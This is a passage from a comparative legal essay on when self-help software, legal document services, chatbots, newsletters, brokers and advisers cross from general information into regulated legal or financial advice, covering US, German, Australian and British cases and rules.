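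The Texas committee that enforces the state's ban on unlicensed practice, made up of six lawyers and three lay people, sued to stop the sales. Texas was already stricter than New York. In 1992 a Dallas appeals court had ruled that a nonlawyer who wrote a self-help manual on wills was practising law, according to *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), a House Research Organization briefing for Texas legislators.

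In January 1999, Judge Barefoot Sanders banned the program from sale in Texas. *Lawyers vs. software* (Truth on the Market, 2011) quotes three of his reasons, which were that the program "purports to select" the right document, "customizes the documents" and creates an "air of reliability". Parsons had argued that practising law required personal contact between two people. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, Sanders disagreed because the Texas statute applied to the use of legal skill, however the customer received it. The on-screen notice disclaimed what Parsons had promised on the box, and it did not prevent the ban.

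Within months, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1507* (1999) changed the definition of the practice of law to exclude designing, publishing or selling "written materials, books, forms, computer software, or similar products", including through a website. The products must "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The exemption doesn't override a separate chapter of Texas law that restricts who may be paid to prepare documents affecting title to land. The change applied immediately, so the Fifth Circuit's *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999) lifted the ban without deciding whether Judge Sanders had been right.

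Under this label test, adding the notice can turn a will-writing program from unlicensed practice into a lawful product, even if its questions and the wills it produces stay the same. The maker does not need to have a lawyer check the forms or show that they work under Texas law.

An earlier draft would have required makers to state that no Texas lawyer had prepared the product. Critics asked what a maker should say if a Texas lawyer had helped, and the final wording avoids that problem. According to the House Research Organization, critics also objected that a maker could print the notice and still claim on the packaging that the program replaces a lawyer. The final version does not specifically forbid this, although a contradictory claim in large type might make the notice unclear.

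### Bankruptcy software

Frankfort Digital Services denied preparing documents and made its customers deny it too. In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso, who was bankrupt, paid $219 for sixty days' use of its Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the program produced a complete set of court forms. It also chose which rules to cite so that he could keep some of his property, and Reynoso testified that he had not typed in the section number that appeared. On the form, which customers sign under penalty of perjury, the program inserted a declaration that he had prepared the bankruptcy by himself and that nobody had given him legal advice, without mentioning the $219.

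Frankfort called the program "an expert system" that "knows the law" and sold access to a "Bankruptcy Vault" of supposed loopholes, such as ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus. The trustee, the official handling Reynoso's case, uncovered the scheme after noticing errors in the petition and asking Reynoso how he had prepared it.

*In Re Jayson Reynoso* (Ninth Circuit, 2007) held that Frankfort had engaged in unlicensed practice. Its program reworded users' answers, decided where they belonged and chose the legal grounds for keeping property, whereas a typist would only have copied the answers into boxes. Together with Frankfort's claims of expertise, this amounted to "personalized — albeit automated — counsel".

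The ruling is strong evidence that automation alone does not take a service outside the definition of practising law. It is weaker evidence about more careful products, because the judges relied on several features "taken together", including a sales pitch close to fraud, and expressly left open whether software alone could count as practising law.

### LegalZoom in Missouri and North Carolina

LegalZoom sold blank forms and a document service, and some customers in Missouri challenged the service but not the forms. Customers of the service answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, so someone without children was not asked about leaving property to them. Software then put the answers into a template written by lawyers from outside Missouri and removed the parts that did not apply. Employees checked spelling, consistency and page layout, then mailed the document.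 Todd Janson paid $121.95 for a will. The customers who sued did not argue that their documents were flawed, and they had never believed they were receiving legal advice.

LegalZoom's television advertisements described its product as "self-help services at your specific direction" and also told viewers that once they had answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over". LegalZoom argued in its brief that the customer creates the document and the software only places the answers in it.

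Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri rejected that argument in August 2011, in *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*. The Missouri Supreme Court had allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits in the 1970s, but buyers of those kits had to follow the instructions and get the form right themselves, while LegalZoom's customers were "passive bystanders" once they had typed in their details. Missouri law also covered "assisting in the drawing" of legal documents for payment. The state's courts let estate agents fill in standard forms, but only as part of a sale and without a separate fee, whereas filling in forms was almost all that LegalZoom charged for.

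Laughrey gave two explanations of why LegalZoom's service was the practice of law. One was "the role played by its human employees". The other was that someone had used Missouri law to program the questionnaire, and that there was "little or no difference" between this and a lawyer who questions a client and then drafts. The first explanation is weak, because correcting spelling takes no legal skill and a fully automated version of the service would not be covered. The second is more convincing, but it would cover almost any program that builds a document from a customer's answers. Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* found the order's reasoning unpersuasive.

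No jury or appeals court tested either explanation. Ten days after the order, the two sides told the judge that they had agreed to settle, according to Schindler's *Skirting the Ethical Line* (2012).

North Carolina's bar had cleared LegalZoom in 2003 and then opposed it from 2008, as the ABA Journal reported. LegalZoom sued, and the two sides reached an agreement that a judge approved in the North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015). They agreed that software which generates a document from a consumer's answers is not law practice if the company meets six conditions:

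- The customer can see the blank template or the finished document before paying.
- A North Carolina lawyer has reviewed every part of every template.
- The company tells customers that its forms do not replace a lawyer.
- The company gives its legal name and address.
- The company does not disclaim liability or limit damages.
- The company does not force customers to bring disputes in another state.

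The judge did not decide whether LegalZoom had ever broken the law. The agreement was to last two years at most, but both sides promised to support a similar bill, which became law in 2016. Providers must also register every year, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Website Document Providers*.

Texas requires only the third of these conditions. The fifth matters most to a customer with a defective will, because it makes the company responsible for the document even though the company needs no law licence. LegalZoom (2015) said the agreement required no material changes to its business. Three years earlier, Schindler had quoted site terms under which the company was "not responsible for any loss", so LegalZoom had presumably dropped that term for North Carolina customers by the time it signed the agreement. If LegalZoom's account is right, conditions like these are a very small burden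 for a large provider.

### The German ruling on smartlaw

In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Laughrey's about a similar product. Wolters Kluwer, a legal publisher without a licence to practise law, ran a contract generator called smartlaw. Users answered mostly multiple-choice questions, and the software assembled a contract from stored clauses. The Hamburg bar sued, won in the first court and lost on appeal.

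The Federal Court of Justice ruled for the publisher. German law reserves legal services to lawyers and others with authorisation. The legal definition, quoted in Solmecke (2022), covers activity "in konkreten fremden Angelegenheiten" (in the concrete affairs of another person) once it requires a legal examination of the individual case. According to the official summary in Betriebs-Berater (2021), a German business-law journal, the judges held that retrieving standard clauses based on a user's chosen answers does not meet this definition. The publisher had written its clauses in advance for typical situations, much like those in a book of forms, and had not examined anyone's particular case. The publisher had advertised an individual contract made in cooperation with a lawyer, according to the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021),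 but this did not change the outcome.

The rulings differ partly because Missouri's statute covers paid help with drafting even if nobody examines the individual case, and partly because LegalZoom's staff handled each order. But the judges also disagreed about when legal judgment takes place. Someone who programs a questionnaire decides in advance which clause each answer will produce. Laughrey treated this as judgment applied to the customer, while the German judges treated it as judgment about a type of case. The German view fits simple contracts well, where the types cover most users, but it fits badly where an unusual fact changes the right answer and the questionnaire doesn't ask about it.

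### Access to justice and consumer protection

Supporters of a narrow definition of law practice argue that people who cannot afford a lawyer may end up with no legal document at all unless they can use a form. In 2012, according to Schindler, a living trust cost about $250 from LegalZoom and could cost thousands of dollars from a lawyer, and by some estimates half of Americans die without a will. The Florida judges in Brumbaugh's case made the related point that people have a constitutional right to represent themselves in court, and that withholding information from them makes that right harder to use.

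The Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission urged North Carolina's legislators to consider the benefits of interactive legal software. An official quoted by Legal News said that competition from nonlawyers can lower prices and "expand access to legal services". Supporters of the Texas exemption said that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal products, while complaints against lawyers were common.

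A familiar weakness of the last argument is that people may never learn that the help they got was bad. A mistake in a will usually comes to light only after the customer has died. Opponents in Texas also objected that someone misled by a book or program had none of the remedies available to a lawyer's client. Even short forms can go wrong. The *Dacey* majority quoted an earlier New York judge's remark that "the simplest often trouble the inexperienced". Reynoso's petition contained errors even though a program had filled it in, and the bankruptcy court found Frankfort's service essentially worthless.

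Comparing the forms with a good lawyer therefore proves little for or against them. A mediocre form is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no will, provided it is valid in their state, but it may leave someone who would otherwise have paid a lawyer worse off, and nobody may notice for decades. Neither side in these cases offered figures on how many customers belonged to each group. Without them, it is hard to justify either a total ban or a rule that requires only a notice. North Carolina's conditions are a reasonable compromise because they leave the product on sale and give the customer someone to sue.

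### A chatbot that drafts a motion

According to Kalish, two recent studies flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. A tenant who missed an eviction hearing and lost, for example, might ask a chatbot what to do. The chatbot might ask when the court papers arrived, suggest a motion to set aside the judgment, draft the argument, and advise the tenant to leave out a complaint about repairs.

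When the chatbot suggests a particular motion, it does what Brumbaugh did with her four sets of divorce papers, and what Sanders objected to in Quicken Family Lawyer. Dacey's defence does not apply, because the chatbot's reply concerns one tenant's case. Brumbaugh also would not have been allowed to ask the chatbot's question about the date. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* draws the line where a system moves from comparative information to "a tailored legal conclusion" about a specific user, and suggesting this motion crosses it.

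The chatbot's drafting goes further than that of any software in these cases. LegalZoom and Wolters Kluwer used prewritten clauses, so a lawyer could check them all in advance, and any two Missouri customers who gave LegalZoom the same answers received the same document. A chatbot composes its argument around what the tenant types. This removes the German court's main reason for treating smartlaw like a book of forms. It also makes North Carolina's exemption nearly impossible to use, because there is no template for a lawyer to review.

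The advice about repairs is strategy, and none of the products that courts allowed gave strategic advice. The closest parallel is Frankfort's vault of loopholes, although leaving out a weak argument is far more respectable than hiding a bankruptcy.

The chatbot's maker would still have some defences. No employee handles the tenant's case, which would matter under Laughrey's first explanation, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether software alone can practise law. The maker of a general-purpose assistant also makes a weaker claim to legal expertise than Frankfort did, or than DoNotPay, whose website carried praise for its "robot lawyer" according to the FTC's *DoNotPay complaint*. And a tenant who only wants a definition of "default judgment", or a clean copy of a handwritten page, is using the chatbot as a reference book or a typist. Under a functional test, whether the chatbot is practising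 law therefore depends on the conversation rather than on a single description of the whole product.

In Texas, a conspicuous notice might be enough for all of these uses. Opponents of the 1999 exemption warned legislators about on-screen "cyber lawyers" that would question users and give opinions on their particular problems, but the legislature passed it.

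## Rules and rulings on brokers, newsletters and general financial guidance

Texas lets a software maker avoid the definition of law practice by printing a notice, but the federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 sets stricter requirements for people who want to recommend investments without registering as advisers. It defines an adviser broadly and excludes several groups only if they meet certain conditions. In the U.S. Code (2010), lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers are excluded if their advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. Brokers must meet the same condition and receive "no special compensation" for the advice. Publishers are excluded if they put out a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

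Congress wrote these conditions for a market in which brokers earned commissions at rates fixed by the stock exchanges and, as part of the service, gave an opinion to customers who asked whether to buy a share. Brokers already had to register under a 1934 law, and the broker exclusion spared them from registering again for giving these opinions. The House of Representatives' *H.R. 10065* (1940), a bill for the Act, already contained the exclusion in almost the same words.

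### Newsletters after *Lowe*

The U.S. Supreme Court's emphasis on personalised advice comes from the case of Christopher Lowe, who ran a registered advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration following his convictions for offences that included taking a client's money. He went on selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. An appeals court ruled that the publisher exclusion did not cover Lowe, and that his record made the newsletters "potentially deceptive commercial speech". The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that Lowe was not an adviser in the Act's sense, so his lack of registration gave the SEC no ground for an injunction.

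The Supreme Court read "bona fide" to mean genuine, so to qualify, a publication has to offer disinterested commentary rather than promotional material for a share. "Regular" circulation rules out bulletins timed to particular market events. Lowe's newsletters had come out less often than advertised, but nothing linked their dates to market movements.

A newsletter can therefore name a fund and urge every reader to buy it. The writer needs no qualification and owes readers no duty of care or loyalty, although the general law against securities fraud still applies. Writers are less protected once they deal with readers individually. Yun Soo Oh Park, who picked shares online as "Tokyo Joe", argued that the SEC could not charge him with fraud under the Act because his advice was not personalised. The SEC alleged that he had also advised subscribers individually by e-mail, and in 2000 a federal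 judge in Illinois let the case go ahead.

### Brokers who advertised advice

The exchanges gave up fixed commissions in 1975, and discount brokers began to undercut the established firms. To justify charging more, those firms sold advice and gave their salespeople titles such as "financial advisor" and "financial consultant". In the 1990s many also began to replace commissions with a yearly fee, usually a percentage of the customer's assets.

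The yearly fee had an advantage for customers, because a broker on commission earns more when the customer trades more, whether or not the trades make sense. In 1995 a committee set up by the SEC's chairman recommended fee-based accounts for that reason. But a yearly fee that covered advice looked a lot like "special compensation", which would have made the brokers advisers with fiduciary duties.

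The SEC proposed to exempt these accounts in 1999 and adopted the final rule in 2005. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Dealing with Scope of Exemption* (2007), a broker could charge an asset-based fee without registering as an adviser if it had no separate contract or fee for the advice, had no discretion to trade on the customer's behalf, and did not offer certain financial planning services. The broker also had to tell customers that the account was a brokerage account, not an advisory one. In effect, firms that met these conditions could keep their advertising, keep giving advice and keep charging the way advisers do, while calling the accounts brokerage accounts.

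The Financial Planning Association, whose members often competed with brokers as registered advisers, sued. It argued that the rule harmed consumers by formalising two levels of protection for similar services, according to WilmerHale's *Court Overturns Fee-Based Brokerage Rule* (2007). The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down by two votes to one in *Financial Planning Ass'n v. S.E.C* (2007). Judge Judith Rogers wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, according to InvestmentNews' *‘Merrill Lynch rule’ struck down*.

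The dispute was over the words "other persons". The Act allows the SEC to exempt "other persons" whom Congress did not mean to cover, and the SEC relied on that power. The majority held that Congress had already dealt with brokers in a separate exclusion, which required them to take no special compensation, so the SEC could not treat brokers who failed that condition as "other persons". Hamilton (2007), in *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down SEC Fee-Based Broker Exemptive Rule*, adds that the majority faulted the SEC for departing from six decades of consistent understanding. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, finding the words ambiguous enough for the SEC to interpret. The securities industry's trade association urged the SEC to ask for a rehearing, but ThinkAdvisor's *FPA Wins Appeal on Merrill/BD Rule; SEC Concedes* (2007) reported that the agency would not.

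The ruling was a clear defeat for relabelling, but it was narrow because it concerned how brokers charged. A broker who gave the same advice on commission kept the exclusion, even with "financial advisor" on their business card.

### Regulation Best Interest and "solely incidental"

Surveys found that many investors could not tell brokers from advisers. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, gave the SEC the power to hold brokers to a standard at least as strict as the one for advisers, and a separate, general power to make rules for both. The SEC chose the general power, and in June 2019 it issued the four-part package set out in Vedder Price's *The New Standards for Investor Protection* (2019): a new standard for brokers called Regulation Best Interest, a short form in which brokers and advisers describe the relationship to their customers, the interpretation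 of advisers' fiduciary duty described earlier, and an interpretation of "solely incidental".

Regulation Best Interest, which firms had to follow from June 30, 2020, applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer. It binds both the firm and the individuals who work for it, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019). The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put its own financial interest first. It must disclose the main facts about the relationship, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and have written policies for dealing with conflicts of interest. The SEC also said that a firm registered only as a broker will generally break the disclosure requirement if it uses "adviser" or "advisor" in its name or titles. Firms registered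 as both brokers and investment advisers, including many of the largest, can keep using those words.

This is a much stronger standard than brokers had before, and on a single recommendation it comes close to an adviser's duty. But an adviser paid by the year has to keep monitoring the portfolio, while a broker's obligation generally ends with the recommendation unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account. The SEC declined to call the broker's standard fiduciary, and the rule gives customers no new right to sue.

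The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding the Solely Incidental Prong of the Broker-Dealer Exclusion* (2019) sets out what advice a broker can give without losing the exclusion. Advice qualifies if it is given in connection with, and is reasonably related to, the broker's business of buying and selling securities for customers. It doesn't have to be minor or rare. A broker may even agree to review an account from time to time and suggest trades, but a broker with unlimited discretion to trade for the customer loses the exclusion.

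This reading gives "solely" very little effect. Even a recommendation about a person's entire savings can be incidental to the trade that earns the commission. But the SEC had a practical reason for its view. If "incidental" meant "unimportant", nearly every full-service broker would become an adviser, and some customers would pay more. Someone who puts $100,000 into a fund and leaves it there for ten years might pay a single commission of $3,000. An adviser charging 1 percent a year would collect about $10,000 over that time, before counting any growth.

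A group of advisers challenged Regulation Best Interest in court, arguing that Dodd-Frank did not allow a weaker standard for brokers than for advisers. Their brief, by the law firm Gupta Wessler (2020), relied on the 2007 ruling throughout. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the rule in 2020 because Congress had given the SEC a general power to make rules for brokers as well as the power to impose the stricter standard.

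### The five-part test for retirement money

Retirement savings also come under ERISA, the federal benefits law that defeated the Corcorans' claim. Anyone paid to give a plan investment advice is a fiduciary under ERISA, with a stricter duty than the SEC imposes. The fiduciary can be personally liable for a breach and may not take commissions on recommendations unless an exemption allows it.

In 1975 the Department of Labor, which enforces this part of ERISA, narrowed the definition of advice by regulation. That regulation is in force again, and the department's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) reprints it. Someone with discretion over a plan's investments can be a fiduciary on that basis. Anyone else must meet all five parts of a test to be one, so a firm without that discretion can avoid the duty by failing any one part.

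First, the person must give advice on the value of an investment or recommend buying or selling it. General education does not meet this condition. Mercer's *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026) notes that employers can still rely on a 1996 bulletin under which investment education for employees is not advice. An employer can explain the difference between shares and bonds, or supply a worksheet for estimating retirement income, without becoming a fiduciary.

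The person must also give the advice **on a regular basis**. Sellers of fixed annuities, insurance contracts that pay a set return, usually deal with a customer once, so most stayed outside ERISA's duty. For the same reason, the duty usually didn't cover someone who advised a departing employee to move a 401(k), the common type of workplace retirement account, into an individual retirement account (IRA), even though this transfer, called a rollover, may be the largest financial decision the employee ever makes.

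There must also be a **mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding**, written or not, that the advice will serve as **a primary basis** for investment decisions. The customer's reliance is not enough if the firm did not share that understanding. Finally, the advice must be **individualised** to the plan's particular needs, which excludes newsletters and a model portfolio sent to every client.

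Suppose a broker phones a small company's pension trustee every month with recommendations that fit the plan, and the trustee always follows them. If the contract states that the recommendations "will not serve as a primary basis" for the trustee's decisions, the broker can make the same calls and still argue that two parts of the test fail. The contract denies that the advice is a primary basis, and a trustee who signed it can hardly claim a mutual understanding to the contrary.

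The clause may not always work, because the regulation also recognises unwritten understandings, and the monthly calls are evidence of one. JD Supra's *The Department of Labor's "Fiduciary Rule," PTE 2020-02* discusses 2021 guidance in which the Labor Department said that a disclaimer in the fine print counts as evidence but does not decide the matter. This functional test relied on an interpretation of the 1975 rule that the Department has since largely abandoned. For now, a firm that uses the clause and then behaves like an adviser has a strong but not certain defence.

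### Attempts to replace the test, from 2010 to 2026

The Labor Department proposed a broader definition of fiduciary in 2010 and withdrew it a year later. In April 2016 it adopted another. Under the 2016 rule, someone could become a fiduciary by making a single paid recommendation to a particular person about a particular investment decision, even with no agreement about how much weight it would carry. Firms could still take commissions if they accepted a best-interest standard. For IRA customers, that standard had to be in a contract the customer could enforce in court.

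Business groups sued, and the Fifth Circuit (2018) threw out all seven rules. Judge Edith Jones wrote for the majority that Congress had used "fiduciary" in its traditional sense, which requires a relationship of trust and confidence. An insurance agent who meets a customer once and earns a commission on the sale does not usually have such a relationship. She also thought that a commission pays for a completed sale, not for advice. According to Justia's summary of *Chamber of Commerce of the USA v. United States Department of Labor* (2018), the majority objected that the Department had relied on a "purely semantic construction" of one provision in isolation.

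Chief Judge Carl Stewart dissented, arguing that the statute covers advice for any compensation, direct or indirect, and that the retirement market had changed enormously since 1975. Greenberg (2018), in *Today's News & Commentary*, noted that another appeals court had upheld the rule the same week in a case about annuities. The Labor Department did not ask the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict.

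In *Corcoran* the Fifth Circuit found that a benefits company gave medical advice, despite how the company described itself. In 2018 the same court gave the seller's role much more weight. The two judgments answer different legal questions, but the 2018 majority's premise is open to doubt, because customers may place trust and confidence in someone because of how the firm advertises. The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, pointed out in 2017 that firms promoted their staff to the public as trusted advisers while trade groups told judges that those staff were salespeople.

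In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the Department kept the 1975 test but read "regular basis" more broadly. According to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026), the Department said rollover advice could count as regular if it began an ongoing relationship. The law firm Davis & Harman (2020) objected that this reading "effectively" eliminated three of the five parts and would make it harder for millions of Americans to get help with investing.

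The Department also withdrew its 2005 "Deseret letter", in which it had said that rollover advice was generally not fiduciary advice, even when combined with a suggestion of what to buy. According to ASPPA, a professional association for the retirement industry, senior Labor Department official Tim Hauser warned firms that were thinking of choosing their words to avoid the new paperwork. He did not think a "wink and a nod" would succeed.

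Federal judges in Florida in 2023 and Texas in 2025 rejected the broader reading. The 1975 text requires regular advice "to the plan", and advice given after a rollover concerns the IRA instead. The judges' interpretation is hard to fault, and it shows why the Department wanted to change the text.

The Federal Register's *Retirement Security Rule* (2023) proposed applying the word "regular" to the adviser's business instead of to the advice each customer received. A person who regularly makes investment recommendations for a living could become a fiduciary on the first recommendation to a new customer, if the circumstances indicated that it reflected the customer's needs. The final version, the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2024), based the test on what a reasonable investor would conclude. Under it, a written disclaimer would not control if it conflicted with the firm's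 marketing or with what the firm told the customer, which would have directly addressed the "not a primary basis" clause.

The 2024 rule never took effect. Two federal judges in Texas suspended it in July 2024. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in November 2025 at the government's request, and both judges cancelled the rule in March 2026. The second judgment, the *Order and Final Judgment* (2026), records that nobody opposed the motion. The Department of Labor's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2026), filed with a group of insurance agents on April 24, confirmed that the Deseret letter was also back in effect.

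So the 1975 test applies again, along with firms' pre-2016 reading of how it treats rollovers. The Department of Labor (2026) has no current plans for another rule. Assistant Secretary Daniel Aronowitz argued that the 2024 rule imposed duties where there was no "relationship of trust and confidence", and that the SEC and the states already regulate brokers and insurance agents. Mercer expects that some firms that had accepted fiduciary status for rollover advice may now decline it.

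Hauser, who has since retired, told Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) that insurance agents should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals without taking on ERISA's obligations. He has a point, because Regulation Best Interest covers securities, and an agent who sells a fixed annuity answers mainly to state insurance rules. Most states have tightened those rules, but they do not impose a fiduciary duty.

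The Department's surviving exemption for commissions does not apply to advice that an interactive website generates solely from an investor's answers, without any human adviser. The Department evidently accepts that a program can give investment advice in ERISA's sense.

### Australia: general advice, personal advice and Westpac

In American law, the limits of advice come from exclusions and old regulations, while Australia's Corporations Act defines personal and general advice directly. Advice on a financial product is personal if the provider has considered one or more of the customer's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other product advice is general. Both kinds normally require a licence, but a provider of personal advice must act in the customer's best interests, while a provider of general advice only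 has to warn customers that it has not taken their circumstances into account.

Two companies in the Westpac banking group were licensed to give only general advice. They offered members of their pension funds a free search for other pension accounts, then phoned them with the results. The callers said at the start that the discussion was general. They asked why a customer might want to combine accounts, and customers typically mentioned lower fees or less paperwork. The callers agreed that these were good reasons and offered to arrange the transfer into the Westpac account during the call. They did not compare the funds' fees or insurance.

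The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the markets regulator, sued Westpac. A trial judge found that the calls contained only general advice, but an appeals court disagreed, and the High Court of Australia unanimously agreed with the appeals court in *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v ASIC* (2021). Westpac argued that wanting lower fees is not particular to any one customer because practically everyone wants them. The judges replied that an objective is still the customer's own even if many people share it. Westpac had asked for the objective and used it to recommend the transfer, so a reasonable customer might well have expected Westpac to have considered it, despite the opening statement.

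The Australian definition left Westpac in a much weaker position than an American broker. Under the five-part test, a broker can win by showing that one part is not met, whereas the Australian regulator needs to prove only that the provider considered one matter, or that a customer might reasonably have thought it did. The disadvantage of the Australian definition is that a cautious firm may refuse to discuss a customer's situation at all and provide only a brochure.

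### Britain: guidance, advice and targeted support

British regulators came to see that caution as a problem in itself. For most authorised firms in the UK, regulated investment advice means a personal recommendation to buy, sell or keep a particular investment, which the firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. The firm must first assess whether the investment suits the customer, which is expensive. Guidance, which can include facts, comparisons and general warnings, doesn't require this assessment.

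A bank might know that a customer had kept £60,000 in a current account for years while inflation reduced its value. If the bank suggested a suitable fund, it risked giving regulated advice, so banks tended to send general information or nothing. A 2024 survey by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that only about 9 percent of adults had received regulated financial advice in the year before the survey.

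Since April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", a category between guidance and advice. The firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, such as large cash savings and no investments, and works out a suggestion, which must be suitable for the group. It can then make that suggestion to a customer who fits the group without examining everything about them, but it must make clear that the suggestion is for people like them and is not individual advice. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

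The publisher of Smartlaw, a German contract generator, had argued that clauses written for typical cases are not advice about a particular one. The British regime describes group suggestions in much the same way but still attaches a duty to them, so a firm gains less from the description. Like the generator's clauses, a group suggestion may not suit the individual customer. A customer with £60,000 in cash who needs it for a house deposit next month fits the group on paper, and the firm will make the wrong suggestion unless it asks about such plans. It is also too early to tell whether the regime leads more people to invest well or mainly helps firms sell their own funds.

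### One fund suggestion from three sources

Suppose Denise, who is 62 and about to retire, has $300,000 in her employer's 401(k). Three sources each suggest that she move all of it to an IRA and buy a particular balanced fund, the same one in each case. Its annual fee is 1 percentage point higher than that of the similar fund she holds now, so she would pay about $3,000 more in the first year.

She reads the first suggestion in a subscription newsletter. Under *Lowe* the publisher is not an adviser, and the article doesn't meet the five-part test because nobody tailored it to her. If the fund turns out to be expensive and mediocre, she has no claim unless the writer committed fraud. A secret payment from the fund company would change that and cast doubt on whether the newsletter was genuine. In Britain and Australia the publisher of a newsletter like this would generally need authorisation,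 because their exemptions for periodicals exclude publications whose main purpose is investment recommendations.

A **broker** makes the second suggestion after asking about Denise's age and savings, and will earn a commission if she agrees. The advice is personal in the ordinary sense, but the broker keeps the Advisers Act exclusion because the advice accompanies a sale. Regulation Best Interest applies, so the broker has to consider the extra cost and the option of leaving the money where it is, and would struggle to justify this rollover unless Denise gained something else from it. ERISA's duty does not apply, since the broker has never advised her plan. If it did, the broker could take the commission only under an exemption, and would normally have to give her a written acknowledgment of fiduciary status and specific reasons for the rollover.

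The third suggestion comes from a registered **investment adviser**, who would charge Denise 1 percent a year on top of the fund's own costs. The adviser owes her a fiduciary duty under securities law from the outset, and must keep reviewing the portfolio if they agree on continuing management. ERISA's stricter duty may still not apply to the rollover, for the same reason it doesn't apply to the broker's. The adviser also still has a financial incentive to recommend the rollover, earning nothing while Denise's money stays in the 401(k) and about $3,000 a year once it moves. A broker who charged a single 3 percent commission would collect $9,000 at once, and the adviser's fees would pass that total in the fourth year if the account kept its value.

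In Britain or Australia, the broker and the adviser would both be giving personal advice and owe Denise largely the same duty. Both countries have banned most commissions on such advice for more than a decade.

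## Rulings on whether advice is protected speech

Denise's broker owes her less than an adviser would because American law treats the broker's advice as part of a sale. People without such an exclusion have sometimes accepted that they give advice but argued that the state cannot require a licence for it, because advice consists of words and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Lowe made this argument about his newsletters in 1985, but the Supreme Court ruled for him on the wording of the Advisers Act and did not decide the constitutional question.

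A free-speech defence could protect firms far more than a change of name, because a legislature can amend a statute to cover the new name or remove an exemption, but it cannot override the First Amendment.

### Conduct, content and viewpoint

Nearly all professional work involves talking, so judges first ask whether a law restricts speech or conduct in the case before them. A law aimed at conduct may incidentally limit speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which a state can enforce against a protester burning a flag because the ban is unrelated to the protester's message. Courts review such laws more leniently than laws aimed at speech. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, a state only has to show that its law is rationally related to a legitimate interest.

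A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of its topic or message. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it. A law that allows one opinion on a topic and forbids the opposite one is viewpoint-based, and courts almost never uphold it. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, get intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A few kinds of speech, including fraud and defamation, have long had less protection, so a state that sues over a false claim to hold a licence has an easier case than one that objects to the advice itself.

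The standard of review a court applies often decides the case. Most licensing laws would pass rational-basis review, but many would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny if the licensed work consisted only of talking.

### *NIFLA*: no separate category for professionals

Some federal appeals courts used to hold that states could regulate "professional speech", meaning what licensed people say to their clients, more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that idea in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required certain crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion, to post notices telling low-income patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. The majority found that this dictated the content of the centres' speech. It also warned that if a licence reduced a speaker's rights, states could weaken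 any group's rights by requiring its members to be licensed.

Under two exceptions the justices kept, states can require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and can regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. Informed consent is the usual example of the second exception. Surgery without consent is an assault, so requiring the surgeon to explain the risks is part of regulating the surgery. California's notice had no connection to any procedure, and the centres had to display it whether or not a patient wanted one.

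*NIFLA* therefore did not threaten the licensing of surgeons, but it was much less clear about people whose whole service is talking. If a doctor writes a prescription, the state can say it is regulating the supply of a drug, but if the doctor only says "you can stop taking this drug", it is harder to find any conduct apart from the words.

### *Upsolve*: free advice on a one-page form

Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, brought a case in which the activity at issue was almost entirely speech. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of these cases the defendant never appears and loses automatically. New York has offered a one-page form for answering such suits since at least 2015, but its boxes use terms like unconscionable contracts and the "doctrine of laches". Upsolve planned to train volunteers who were not lawyers to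 tell people whether to answer, which boxes to tick and where to file the form. The volunteers would work for free from a guide reviewed by outside experts, and would promise to follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. One of them, a South Bronx pastor named John Udo-Okon, submitted a petition from 114 people who wanted his advice.

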